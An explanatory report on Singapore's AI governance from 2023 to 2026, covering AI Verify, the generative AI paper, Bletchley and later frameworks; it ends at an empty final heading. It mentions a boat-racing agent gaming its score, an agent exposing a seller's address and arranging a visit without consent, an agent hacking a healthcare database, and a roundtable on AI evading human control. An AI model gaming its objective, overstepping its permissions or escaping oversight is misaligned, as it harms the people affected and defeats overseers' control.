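# Singapore's AI governance in 2023: the AI Verify Foundation, the generative AI paper, the Bletchley summit and the National AI Strategy 2.0

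## The AI Verify toolkit and the foundation set up to develop it

In 2023 Singapore took four steps on AI governance without passing an AI law. In June it opened the source code of AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems, and handed it to a new AI Verify Foundation. The same week it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text and images. In November it took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and in December it launched its second national AI strategy.

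The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed the toolkit, both regulates Singapore's digital and media industries and promotes their growth. Before 2023, its approach to AI was to give advice. The voluntary Model AI Governance Framework, issued in January 2019 and revised in January 2020, asks organisations to keep automated decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and to put human well-being first. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole regime as advisory and non-binding. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, gives two reasons for this approach in its explainer *AI Verify*: the government did not want to deter investment, and a country of Singapore's size expects to adapt to other countries' rules more than to set rules itself.

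ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In June 2023, the communications minister Josephine Teo joked that a year earlier people might have taken the name for a dating app (Teo, 2023, *Transcript of Speech by Minister for Communications and Information Mrs Josephine Teo*). By then AI Verify had been in pilot use for a year, but its designers had built it for an older kind of AI.

### How a company tests a system

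IMDA and Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission, released AI Verify in May 2022 as a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features for early users to try and criticise. Its testing framework is a document that lists principles and explains how to check a system against each. Its toolkit is software that runs the measurements and records the answers.

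The pilot had working checks for eight principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, robustness, fairness, accountability, and human agency and oversight. Security, data governance and "inclusive growth" (benefit to society and the environment) were listed without a method of assessment. By the open-source release in June 2023, the toolkit had checks for all eleven.

Explainability is an example of how the framework turns a principle into steps a company can take. The framework defines the term roughly as the ability to assess what led a system to its decision, then sets criteria for it. Under one criterion, the developer runs a method that shows which inputs drove the model's output. This is a technical test, and the toolkit supplies known open-source software for it, such as SHAP, which splits a single prediction into the contribution of each input. Another criterion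 concerns the developer's preference for models that people can interpret. Software can't measure that preference, so the company documents why it chose the model and what trade-offs it made. AI Verify calls this second kind of evidence a process check.

Only explainability, fairness and robustness have technical tests. Robustness means that a model still performs as expected when it meets unexpected input. The other eight principles are assessed only through documents. The current version, set out in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, has 106 process checks, including 17 on safety and 15 on transparency. One transparency check is whether the company has an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence for it is the policy document. The final report lists which documents exist. A checklist of this sort reveals little about whether the policy is good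 or whether staff follow it.

A company downloads the toolkit and runs it on its own systems, so it does not have to send its model or data elsewhere. An interface guides the user through the steps, and a "guided fairness tree" helps the user find a fairness measure that suits the case. The software then produces a report with the test results and the completed checklist, and the company decides who sees it.

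A hypothetical loan model shows what such a test can find. The bank using it has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in each group are creditworthy.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Other applicants approved | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| All applicants approved | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

One common fairness measure compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants only. The rate is 90% for group A and 70% for group B, a gap of 20 percentage points, which means the model rejects creditworthy people in group B three times as often. Another measure compares approval rates across all applicants. That rate is 50% for both groups, so there is no gap.

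Both results are correct, so the bank's choice of measure matters a great deal. The fairness tree can guide that choice, and one process check is whether the bank has evidence of a strategy for making it. But the bank itself specifies the groups to compare and supplies the record of who was creditworthy. That record is incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

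AI Verify also has no rule that a gap of 20 points is too large. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". The framework has a place for thresholds, but IMDA left it empty in the pilot because both AI and the methods for testing it were changing too fast, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. IMDA planned to collect suitable values later, as more companies used the tool. Meanwhile, each company sets its own benchmark and the test shows whether its system meets it. The invented bank's model would meet a benchmark of no more than 25 points but miss one of 10. AI Verify therefore checks a company's claim about its system, and a modest claim is easier to meet. IMDA warns in its launch material that a tested system may still carry risks or biases.

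The 2023 version also could not test chatbots, a more awkward limit given the timing, because their replies seldom have one right answer to compare them with. It handled only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers and then classifies new cases or predicts a number. It worked on most tables of data and sets of images.

### Who owns the Foundation and who steers it

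Teo announced the AI Verify Foundation on 7 June 2023 at a technology conference in Singapore. IMDA argued that the foundation was needed because the science of AI testing was young and no agency could develop it alone. If the toolkit's code were open, companies and researchers anywhere could improve it and eventually extend it to generative AI.

The Foundation is a not-for-profit company that IMDA wholly owns, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*. It launched with seven premier members: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company belonging to the Singapore state investor Temasek. It also had more than 60 general members, according to the launch release in PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), though Microsoft's copy of the release, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), gives "more than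 50". The general members included Adobe, Meta, the Singaporean bank DBS and the Chinese AI company SenseTime. The Edge Singapore also names Huawei. American and Chinese technology companies thus joined the same body while their governments were separating the two industries.

Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, premier and general members are partners under contract, not members in the legal sense. The Foundation is a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders in which the legal members ordinarily hold the ultimate rights.

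Premier members get a seat on the governing committee, which guides the Foundation's strategy and sets the direction of its product development. Each appoints one representative with one vote, and the representatives elect the chair. The chair may appoint other people to the committee, but they cannot vote. General members have no vote. With seven premier members, a quorum was five, so three votes could in principle carry a decision. IMDA had one vote, like the other premier members, but it retained ownership of the company. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides to open them.

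Separate membership agreements, which the charter refers to, set out the other benefits and duties of each class. Under the charter, new code must be licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and members own whatever they build with the Foundation's code. The charter itself doesn't require members to test their products or publish the results. Anyone may download the toolkit, and outsiders may also contribute code, so the main benefit of joining is a vote for premier members and, for other members, a place in a network of firms, testers and officials. The 2023 primer advertised the chance to "shape" a testing framework developed by a regulator.

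### Self-testing and the influence of industry

That offer points to an obvious weakness, which is that some of the companies whose systems AI Verify might test have helped to write the tests. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) records that ten organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and DBS, had tried the pilot or commented on it before its release. A year later, Google and Microsoft gained two of the seven votes on the committee. Even if they act in good faith, the committee could give priority to tests that its members find convenient and leave the question of thresholds unaddressed.

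The main argument for including them, made by Teo, is that the private sector and researchers have expertise the government lacks and would help produce better tests. Kathy Baxter of Salesforce gave the *Straits Times* a different reason, that a foundation with many members spreads decisions beyond "the same handful of individuals" (Chia, 2023, *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*). Baxter was not quite a neutral witness, since Salesforce was one of the seven members with a vote and the sixty-odd others had none.

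Open code is the better reply, because anyone can inspect how the software calculates a gap between two groups, and a critic who thinks a test is missing can write it. But the licence covers only the code. Outsiders cannot see why one test was put on the roadmap and another was not, and a test that a critic adds to a private copy will not have IMDA's name on it.

I think self-testing is the more basic problem with any scheme like this one, because a company can choose a flattering measure, test until the numbers look good, and withhold a bad report. IMDA had a practical reason for accepting this, because few firms would hand their models and customer data to an outsider. Open code helps only a little, since a correct calculation on data picked to give a good result is still misleading.

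IMDA responded that self-assessment was a first step. At the pilot stage, the article *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, on the OECD's AI policy site, had already listed independent testers and certification bodies among the things Singapore would need. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium's vice president called third-party test laboratories an essential part of the field. Independent testing was still a plan in 2023, and the Foundation's later work has largely been an attempt to carry out that plan and catch up with generative AI.

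### From a toolkit to a market for testers

IMDA and the Foundation began to catch up on 31 October 2023, when they opened a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, a project in which companies try out tests together. The sandbox came with a draft catalogue of existing tests for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Lai and colleagues, the catalogue proposed a minimum set of tests before release, covering robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data handling. IMDA's *List of Participants in Sandbox* has 16 names, including model developers such as Anthropic and Google, the bank OCBC, and the auditors Deloitte and EY. Anthropic gave IMDA access to some of its models so that the agency could practise red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

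The software toolkit Project Moonshot followed in May 2024. It is open source and made for testing language models, through red teaming and through benchmarks, which are essentially sets of test questions. One example in the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks whether nasi lemak, which is Malay, is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. A model that does well on American tests may get this wrong, which would matter to a company serving Singaporean customers. The 2022 toolkit stayed in use for traditional models, and in May 2025 IMDA revised the process checks to cover generative AI as well.

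By then the Foundation had turned to independent testing. In a pilot that began in February 2025, it matched 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations deploying generative AI, TechNode Global reported. The testers found it hard to narrow general risks down to tests for a particular application, and the pilot led to a recommendation to involve subject experts at every stage. In July the Foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. They introduce participants to testers for free and have been working towards paying part of the testers' fees. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects, but they are not expected to say whether a system complies with their rules.

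Alongside it, IMDA drew up a voluntary starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit covers five common risks, including made-up answers, data leaks and prompts designed to trick the system. It also explains how to judge whether results meet a threshold, a step that AI Verify had left out.

On 14 October 2026 IMDA added a second kit, for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks on a person's behalf. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported examples of what can go wrong, given by IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong. In one, an agent handling an online sale gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller. A test of the outcome alone might have counted the sale as well handled. Under the kit, testers should therefore examine what an agent does throughout a task and keep testing after release.

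On the same day, the Foundation named the first five firms in its AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Teo had announced the programme in May. It is the most direct answer so far to the complaint about self-testing, because companies that want an outside test can now find a tester the Foundation has vetted. The Foundation examines applicants' technical skill, finances and capacity, and charges them no fee. Accreditation lasts a year.

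Accreditation under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is still narrow. It recognises firms for particular kinds of test on generative AI applications, and each result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. It does not cover audits of how a company governs its AI, so it leaves out the process checks that make up the larger part of AI Verify. No company has to hire a tester or publish the tester's findings. Applicants must also show a commitment to doing business in Singapore, a condition that has more to do with IMDA's task of promoting an industry than with the quality of a test.

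The Foundation now has nine premier members. Amazon Web Services, Dell and Resaro have joined, and Aicadium is no longer among them. This renews the earlier question about influence, because Resaro now has a vote on the strategy of the body that accredits it. The Foundation's charter gives the governing committee no explicit part in judging individual applicants, which limits the conflict, but four of the first five accredited firms have no such vote.

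## The June 2023 discussion paper on generative AI

The June 2023 discussion paper dealt with systems such as chatbots, which AI Verify could not test at the time. IMDA wrote it with Aicadium, Temasek's AI company, and the AI Verify Foundation's website carries it under the title *Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance*. The paper was intended for senior leaders in government and business and was not binding. IMDA and Aicadium offered it as a set of ideas and accepted no liability for its accuracy. Both had an interest in the spread of AI, since Aicadium sells AI products to companies and IMDA's job includes developing the economy.

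The paper is mainly about foundation models, which developers train on broad data and other companies then adapt for their own purposes. A fault in a foundation model can therefore appear in every product built on it.

### Six risks

Generative models make convincing mistakes, and IMDA and Aicadium cite wrong answers to medical questions as an example. They dislike the usual term, "hallucination", because it suggests that the model has a mind. They prefer "confabulation" because the model fills gaps with plausible material.

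A model may also memorise private records from its training data and repeat them to a stranger. Research cited in the paper found that models memorise nouns and numerals, which are most likely to identify someone, faster than other parts of a sentence. Users also disclose secrets in their prompts. Samsung employees reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to check it for errors, at a time when OpenAI trained on users' prompts unless they opted out.

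The third risk combines disinformation, toxic content and cyber-threats. Researchers at the security company Check Point produced a complete attack, from phishing email to malicious program, using only plain English prompts. Filters are an imprecise defence, because one that refuses any prompt beginning "The Holocaust was" would block a history lesson as well as hate speech.

On copyright, the paper cites Getty Images' lawsuit over the use of its photographs in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so an artist may have no claim against a model that only imitates a style. The paper's example of bias is that image generators tended to show people in ragged clothes with primitive tools when asked for an "African worker", and happy, affluent people when asked for a "European worker".

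These examples come mostly from press reports and published research. The only testing done for the paper was by Aicadium, which generated some images to show gender stereotypes.

### Alignment and existential risk

The sixth risk is that an AI system pursues something other than what people intend. Designers have to state an objective precisely, usually as a number for the system to increase, and that number is often a crude substitute for what they want. The paper's example, from OpenAI's blog, is an agent that played a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to race well, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent went in circles hitting the same targets, and its score rose even though it kept crashing.

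IMDA and Aicadium write that the agent crashed "purposely", which is odd after their warning against reading mental states into AI. The agent only did what the score rewarded. A more capable agent with the same objective would probably have exploited the mistake more thoroughly, so the problem gets worse as systems improve.

A chatbot's objective is even harder to specify, because developers want it to be both helpful and harmless. If they put too much weight on avoiding harm, its replies are safe but of little use, while too much weight on helping may lead it to produce toxic material on request.

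Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. With invented scores out of 10, a refusal might get 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, and a full answer might get 9 and 6. If the two qualities count equally, the answer scores higher, 7.5 to 5.5. If helpfulness counts for a fifth of the total, the refusal scores higher, 8.2 to 6.6. People have to choose those weights and decide what counts as harm.

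The main remedy in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a scoring model to predict which ones people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well. IMDA and Aicadium report that this makes models better at following instructions and reduces toxic output, but does not solve bias. It also brings back the original difficulty, because the score stands in for human approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right.

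The paper covers existential risk, the risk that very powerful AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, in one short box. IMDA and Aicadium acknowledge prominent experts' warnings and list their proposals: an oversight agency, controls on very large models, and limits on access to computing power. They agree that very powerful AI needs to be monitored, then turn to "real and present risks". They do not say who should do the monitoring, or what should happen if monitoring reveals a danger. That focus is defensible in a paper about how businesses can adopt chatbots, but the paper does not respond to the experts' three proposals.

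### Six dimensions of policy

The paper groups its proposals under six "dimensions": accountability, data use, model development and deployment, assurance and evaluation, safety and alignment research, and the public good.

Accountability is difficult because an application and its underlying model often come from different companies. When a shop's chatbot misinforms a customer, it can be hard to tell which company's part failed. IMDA and Aicadium borrow from cloud computing, where a provider such as Amazon Web Services sets out which security measures it handles and which the customer handles. For AI, the model's developer might be responsible for how it trained and tested the model, and the shop for the data it connected and the uses it allowed. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a cloud provider knows fairly well what its servers will do, whereas the developer of a foundation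 model, as IMDA and Aicadium concede, may not foresee how the model will fail.

The paper also proposes a standard disclosure, like the nutrition label on food, so that the shop knows what it is getting. It would cover a model's abilities and limits, test results, training data, safeguards, and intended and restricted uses. To label content for the public, companies that make image and video generators would attach a cryptographic record of where a file came from, and platforms such as TikTok would tell viewers when they detect AI-generated content.

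On data, IMDA and Aicadium mainly want governments to clarify existing law. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act lets organisations collect personal information from the public internet without consent if doing so is reasonable, but nobody had established whether scraping the internet to train a model was reasonable. The paper calls for guidelines on such questions and on copyright, with protections such as a way for people to correct false information about themselves in a model's output.

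In 2023 each developer chose its own benchmarks, so buyers could not easily compare models. IMDA and Aicadium wanted common measures of safety, performance and energy use, and independent testers to supplement the developers' own checks. The existing tests for classifiers did not work for generative models, because they count how often a model picks the right answer from a fixed list, and models that generate text do not choose from one.

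A test that scores summaries by counting the words they share with a reference summary can score a dangerous summary above a correct one. Suppose the reference summary of a doctor's letter is "The patient should not take aspirin". The summary "The patient should take aspirin" shares five of those six words, while the correct summary "This patient must avoid aspirin" shares only two. For many tasks, such as writing a story, there is no reference answer, and the tester has to rely on human judges, who may disagree.

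The paper also recommends that governments fund alignment research, because it lagged behind the development of the models. The research would aim to show how a model arrives at its output, keep the model within acceptable bounds, and make it withstand failures and attacks. The paper recommends doing some of this work in Asia, to draw on more talent and bring in other ethical norms. That makes good sense for deciding what a harmless answer is, since societies differ on it, but matters less for keeping a model under control, because a method that works in California should work in Singapore. The paper gives no budget for this work. In its discussion of the public good, it adds consumer education, job training and shared infrastructure for small companies.

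### The case against early regulation

IMDA and Aicadium noticed that discussion abroad was moving towards government control over how companies develop models. They advised a "calibrated approach", mainly because, they argued, rules can't work until governments have the capacity to apply them and tools and standards exist to support them.

This argument is convincing for rules that depend on measurement. A legal limit on a chatbot's rate of false answers would have meant little when nobody agreed how to measure the rate. But a company can disclose its training sources, report accidents or compensate victims without any benchmark, and most of the proposed nutrition label doesn't need one. The paper also expresses the hope that AI testing will one day resemble drug testing. Drug companies run trials largely because they cannot sell a drug without them. If AI companies also need a legal duty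 before they will pay for good tests, a government that waits for those tests before regulating could wait a long time.

The paper's second argument is that existing laws may be adequate, with updates where necessary. Three years later MDDI (2026), the digital ministry under which IMDA works, gave Parliament examples. Employers who use AI must still comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can disrupt AI-enabled scams under the Online Criminal Harms Act. The same reply also shows a limit of this argument, because Singapore had needed a new law against manipulated content of election candidates. Existing laws are also easier to apply to the company that uses a model than to the developer, who may be abroad and never deal with the person harmed. The paper partly reflects this when it recommends existing laws particularly for "deployment and downstream use".

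Its third argument is that overly strict rules on open-source models could stifle innovation by hindering collaboration and access. That is a reason to write such rules carefully or to exempt some open models, but not a reason to oppose a law on other matters.

The European Union chose binding law. Its AI Act sets "horizontal" rules, which apply across industries, to provide "a consistent and high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, according to an EU text published by the Austrian Parliament. The need for consistency is the best argument against voluntary guidelines, because they mostly influence companies that already want to be careful. Those companies then bear costs that their careless competitors avoid.

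The EU has had trouble putting this into practice. The same text refers to "implementation challenges", and the title of the amending law of 8 July 2026, given in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), refers to "simplification". Proposals summarised that April in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) would delay the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. This partly supports Singapore's argument about timing. Even so, companies know roughly what a postponed law will require and when, which gives them more certainty than Singapore's guidelines do.

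### The frameworks of 2024 and 2026

Singapore expanded the paper into the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which was released as a draft in January 2024 and finalised in May. Like its predecessors, the framework is voluntary. It keeps the paper's six dimensions, makes content labelling a separate dimension, and adds security and incident reporting, for a total of nine.

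The additions are more practical than most of the 2023 text. Under incident reporting, outside researchers who find a flaw would tell the developer, which would have a fixed time to fix it before the flaw is made public. In ordinary software, this is typically 90 days. Companies would also report serious accidents. In October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot of such reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The accountability chapter raises the idea of no-fault insurance, which would pay victims without first deciding who was to blame.

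The framework also discusses the limits of current methods more openly. People can remove the records that identify AI-generated content, and current tests "fall far short" of a robust assessment. Human feedback, the main alignment method, also has limitations. The 2023 paper put existential risk in a separate box, but the framework lists "future catastrophic risks" with bias and hallucination as reasons for alignment research. It suggests that policymakers define risk thresholds above which advanced models would face extra oversight, but it does not set any itself.

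By January 2026, when IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, companies were using AI agents. The framework shows how agents change the old risk of mistakes. If an agent managing a warehouse invents a stock figure, other agents may order too much or too little before anybody notices.

IMDA recommends that companies limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls, and inform and train users. Companies can limit an agent's reach, for example, by letting it read a database but not change it, or by requiring a person's approval before a large payment. IMDA admits that people cannot watch every step once agents work at scale, and that approvers may come to trust the agents too readily. It therefore advises companies to reserve human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to audit whether approvers are still paying attention.

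IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The new version has more on third-party agents and agents working together, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reported.

Two of the 2023 proposals became more concrete in July 2026. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* introduced a "chatbot info card" that explains a chatbot's abilities, limits, safety practices and use of data. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026) reported that Teo compared it to a medicine label. The card resembles the 2023 nutrition label, but it is for people who use a chatbot rather than companies building on a model.

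The privacy regulator also issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI. Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026) reports that the guidelines require companies to tell consumers explicitly when they use personal data to train or improve a model. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* describes the guidelines as advisory, although the data protection law behind them is binding. Companies consulted on the draft asked for more examples of when data counts as publicly available, so the 2023 question about trawling the internet remains open.

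### Whether Singapore needs a general AI law

Members of Parliament have repeatedly questioned the voluntary approach in 2026. In February, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk AI tools. MDDI replied that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing", the same argument as in the June 2023 paper.

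In May, Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would trigger a change from voluntary guidance on agents to enforceable standards. It was the right question, because a government that plans to regulate once the tests are ready should be able to define "ready". MDDI named no trigger and promised to monitor how industries use agents.

The Singapore government shifted its position slightly on 20 May, when it stated in an update to its national AI strategy that it was "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation". It said it would not hesitate to legislate "where necessary and effective", but had found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first. When Alex Yeo asked in July what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation, MDDI listed three considerations: how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures work. These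 would help officials judge a particular case but are too general for a company to predict the result. In September Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosure for sensitive uses such as healthcare and children's services. MDDI called the info card a "voluntary baseline" and referred to the same considerations.

Other ministers have been less inclined to wait. In July the law minister, Edwin Tong, said that Singapore no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies (CNA, *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented*, 2026). Teo wrote in September that AI would in time need something like the safety regime of civil aviation (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). Aviation depends on thousands of standards and regulations, many of them compulsory, so the comparison suggests much more than info cards. Teo added that the safeguards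 for advanced AI still needed research and testing, which would take time.

Parliament returned to the subject in October, after an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database. Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). A day later Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told MPs that existing guidelines and regulations already applied to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). On 4 November Tan Kiat How's colleague Jasmin Lau described work on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026). By early December the government had announced no decision on a general AI law.

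## Singapore at the Bletchley summit and in international safety work

The AI Safety Summit brought governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups to Bletchley Park in Britain on 1–2 November 2023. They discussed the risks of "frontier AI", the hosts' term for the most capable general-purpose models, and how countries could work together to reduce those risks.

Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong joined the summit by video at the invitation of British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, while Josephine Teo attended in person. The invitation followed a partnership the two leaders had launched in September, which covered international AI standards, according to *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Lee argued for a practical, risk-based approach, in which precautions depend on how much harm a use of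 AI could do, and for including more participants in safety work.

Lee was more candid a week later at a Bloomberg forum. Goh (2023) reported in *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience, understand pitfalls* that Lee admitted the government knew no more about AI than the industry did and needed experience with it to regulate it well. Lee also thought that people could eventually build a machine as intelligent as a human, but saw a contradiction in the idea of controlling one, because nobody could program a machine that smart to be stupid enough to let itself be killed.

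### The roundtable on loss of control

Teo had chaired a roundtable on much the same problem at Bletchley on 1 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises all eight roundtables.

Teo's group considered the models of the time fairly easy to control because they needed a person to prompt them, usually failed when they had to plan towards a goal, and could do little in the physical or digital world on their own. The group expected future models to improve in all these respects, and AI agents have since done so. It also warned that a system with high cognitive abilities may not decide as a human would, and might consider actions its developers never intended.

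The group held that current models did not pose an existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But it saw too little evidence to rule out that a future model could threaten humanity's existence if it were misaligned, misused or poorly controlled, and it gave no probability for this.

Even so, according to the summary, stronger action in the near term "may be suitable". This could mean tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or potentially even a pause, while people kept using existing AI and researchers worked on safety. The summary also includes the main objection to a pause, that it works only if governments can stop bad actors from evading it. With or without a pause, societies could agree which decisions they should never hand to an AI system, and developers could test models in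 secure environments.

This summary of a conversation goes well beyond the June discussion paper's brief treatment of existential risk, but it is not Singapore's policy. The UK published it as chair of the summit and stated that it was not British policy either.

Teo agreed more with the summary's account of the problem than with its proposed solution. A month later Teo (2023), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference*, told delegates that autonomous agents might act against the interests of human societies, and that "there is no reason why it cannot happen". Teo did not propose a pause. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September 2026 that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry of the superpowers and the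 money at stake.

### What Singapore agreed to

Singapore left Bletchley with three agreements. The broadest was the Bletchley Declaration, signed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Hirdaramani's *The UK's AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously* reports that the signatories agreed to cooperate in identifying the risks of frontier AI and to adopt policies based on those risks. The Declaration has no legal force. When the MP Louis Chua asked what Singapore would do next, the Ministry of Communications and Information cited the country's partnerships with Britain and the United States and its support for work at the UN and elsewhere, but announced no new domestic measures (*MCI's response to PQ on Government's Approach On Governing Safe and Responsible AI Development*, 2023).

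More than 100 organisations and individuals had objected to the summit's agenda in an open letter. They argued that it neglected harms AI was already causing, such as unfair predictive policing, and that the organisers had sidelined civil society. Lee's call for more diverse participants partly addressed the second complaint, though the next agreement involved far fewer participants.

On 2 November ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI joined a statement on safety testing. China was not among them. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. This meant little for Singapore, which had no leading frontier developer. Two other parts mattered more. Governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in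 their own testing capacity. They also planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. A country that imports its most advanced models has a lot to gain from such sharing, but the wording lets the testing country decide what to pass on.

The third agreement was the most concrete, because it named two agencies and gave them a task. On the same day, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to test frontier models before and after release. The institute's first two partnerships were with its American counterpart and the Singapore government. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Teo said that IMDA would work with the institute to build "capabilities and tools for evaluating frontier AI models". The two governments announced no deadline or budget for the work.

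### The mapping between AI Verify and the American framework

On 12 October 2023, three weeks before the Bletchley summit, Singapore and the United States presented a mapping, or "crosswalk", between AI Verify and the AI Risk Management Framework at a meeting in Washington. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued the framework in January as a voluntary guide that groups an organisation's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

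A company that works in both countries may have customers who ask about either framework. Suppose a Singaporean firm sells software for screening job applicants, built on another supplier's model. It has already completed AI Verify when an American customer asks how it meets "Govern 6", the part of the US framework on risks from third-party software and data. The table published by NIST (2023) matches Govern 6 to AI Verify checks on transparency, reproducibility, safety, data governance and accountability, so the firm can look up its answers to those checks and reuse the supporting documents. Without the table, it would have to work out which of its records were relevant, and might repeat an assessment it had already done.

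AI Verify and NIST's framework don't match exactly. One check in AI Verify may appear under several American categories, and its technical tests have no equivalent because NIST's framework comes without testing software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* points out that the test results can still be useful, for example when the American guidance suggests comparing how well a system performs for different groups. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), from Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, calls the two frameworks "interoperable", which is generous because the mapping only shows which parts correspond. Both frameworks are voluntary, so the mapping saves paperwork but gives a company no legal clearance in either country. NIST (2025) published a second mapping, for generative AI, in May 2025.

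At the Washington meeting, the two governments also announced a bilateral AI Governance Group. According to the *U.S.-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2023) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the group was meant to advance shared principles and exchange information on safe and responsible AI. Participants in a business roundtable held alongside the meeting called for less fragmented rules. IMDA's AI Verify Foundation was one of Singapore's seven business representatives there.

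### Twelve questions and a safety institute

The Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good took place on 4–6 December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and brought together 42 delegates from 16 countries. It aimed to identify the right questions about AI and leave the answers for later. The government designed the conference with the Topos Institute, a research organisation.

The delegates wrote 12 questions, which Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information listed in *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023). Several concern safety. One is how to reduce both catastrophic risks and ongoing harms when people disagree about how severe and how likely they are. Another is how to find out which values AI systems should follow and build those values in. Others deal with education, scientific research and data sharing.

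Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024) describes the questions as "foundational yet tractable", but "tractable" doesn't suit all of them. Governments could indefinitely discuss "What are optimal governance structures and regulatory measures for AI?", although the delegates outlined ways to measure progress.

The questions may have had some influence abroad. Four people at the conference also sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which was about to hold its first in-person meeting. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, claimed that the questions had informed the UN body's discussions and Singapore's own research priorities. Teo's ministry had organised the conference, so her claim is weak evidence of the questions' influence.

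By November 2024 Singapore had also made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. On 6 November Britain and Singapore signed a memorandum to strengthen cooperation between their institutes. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists four areas: safety research, international standards, information sharing and joint development of tests. The memorandum also covers intellectual property rights, a practical obstacle when two countries build tests together. A year after Bletchley, the governments reported "active exchanges" but announced no results from joint tests.

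### The Singapore Consensus

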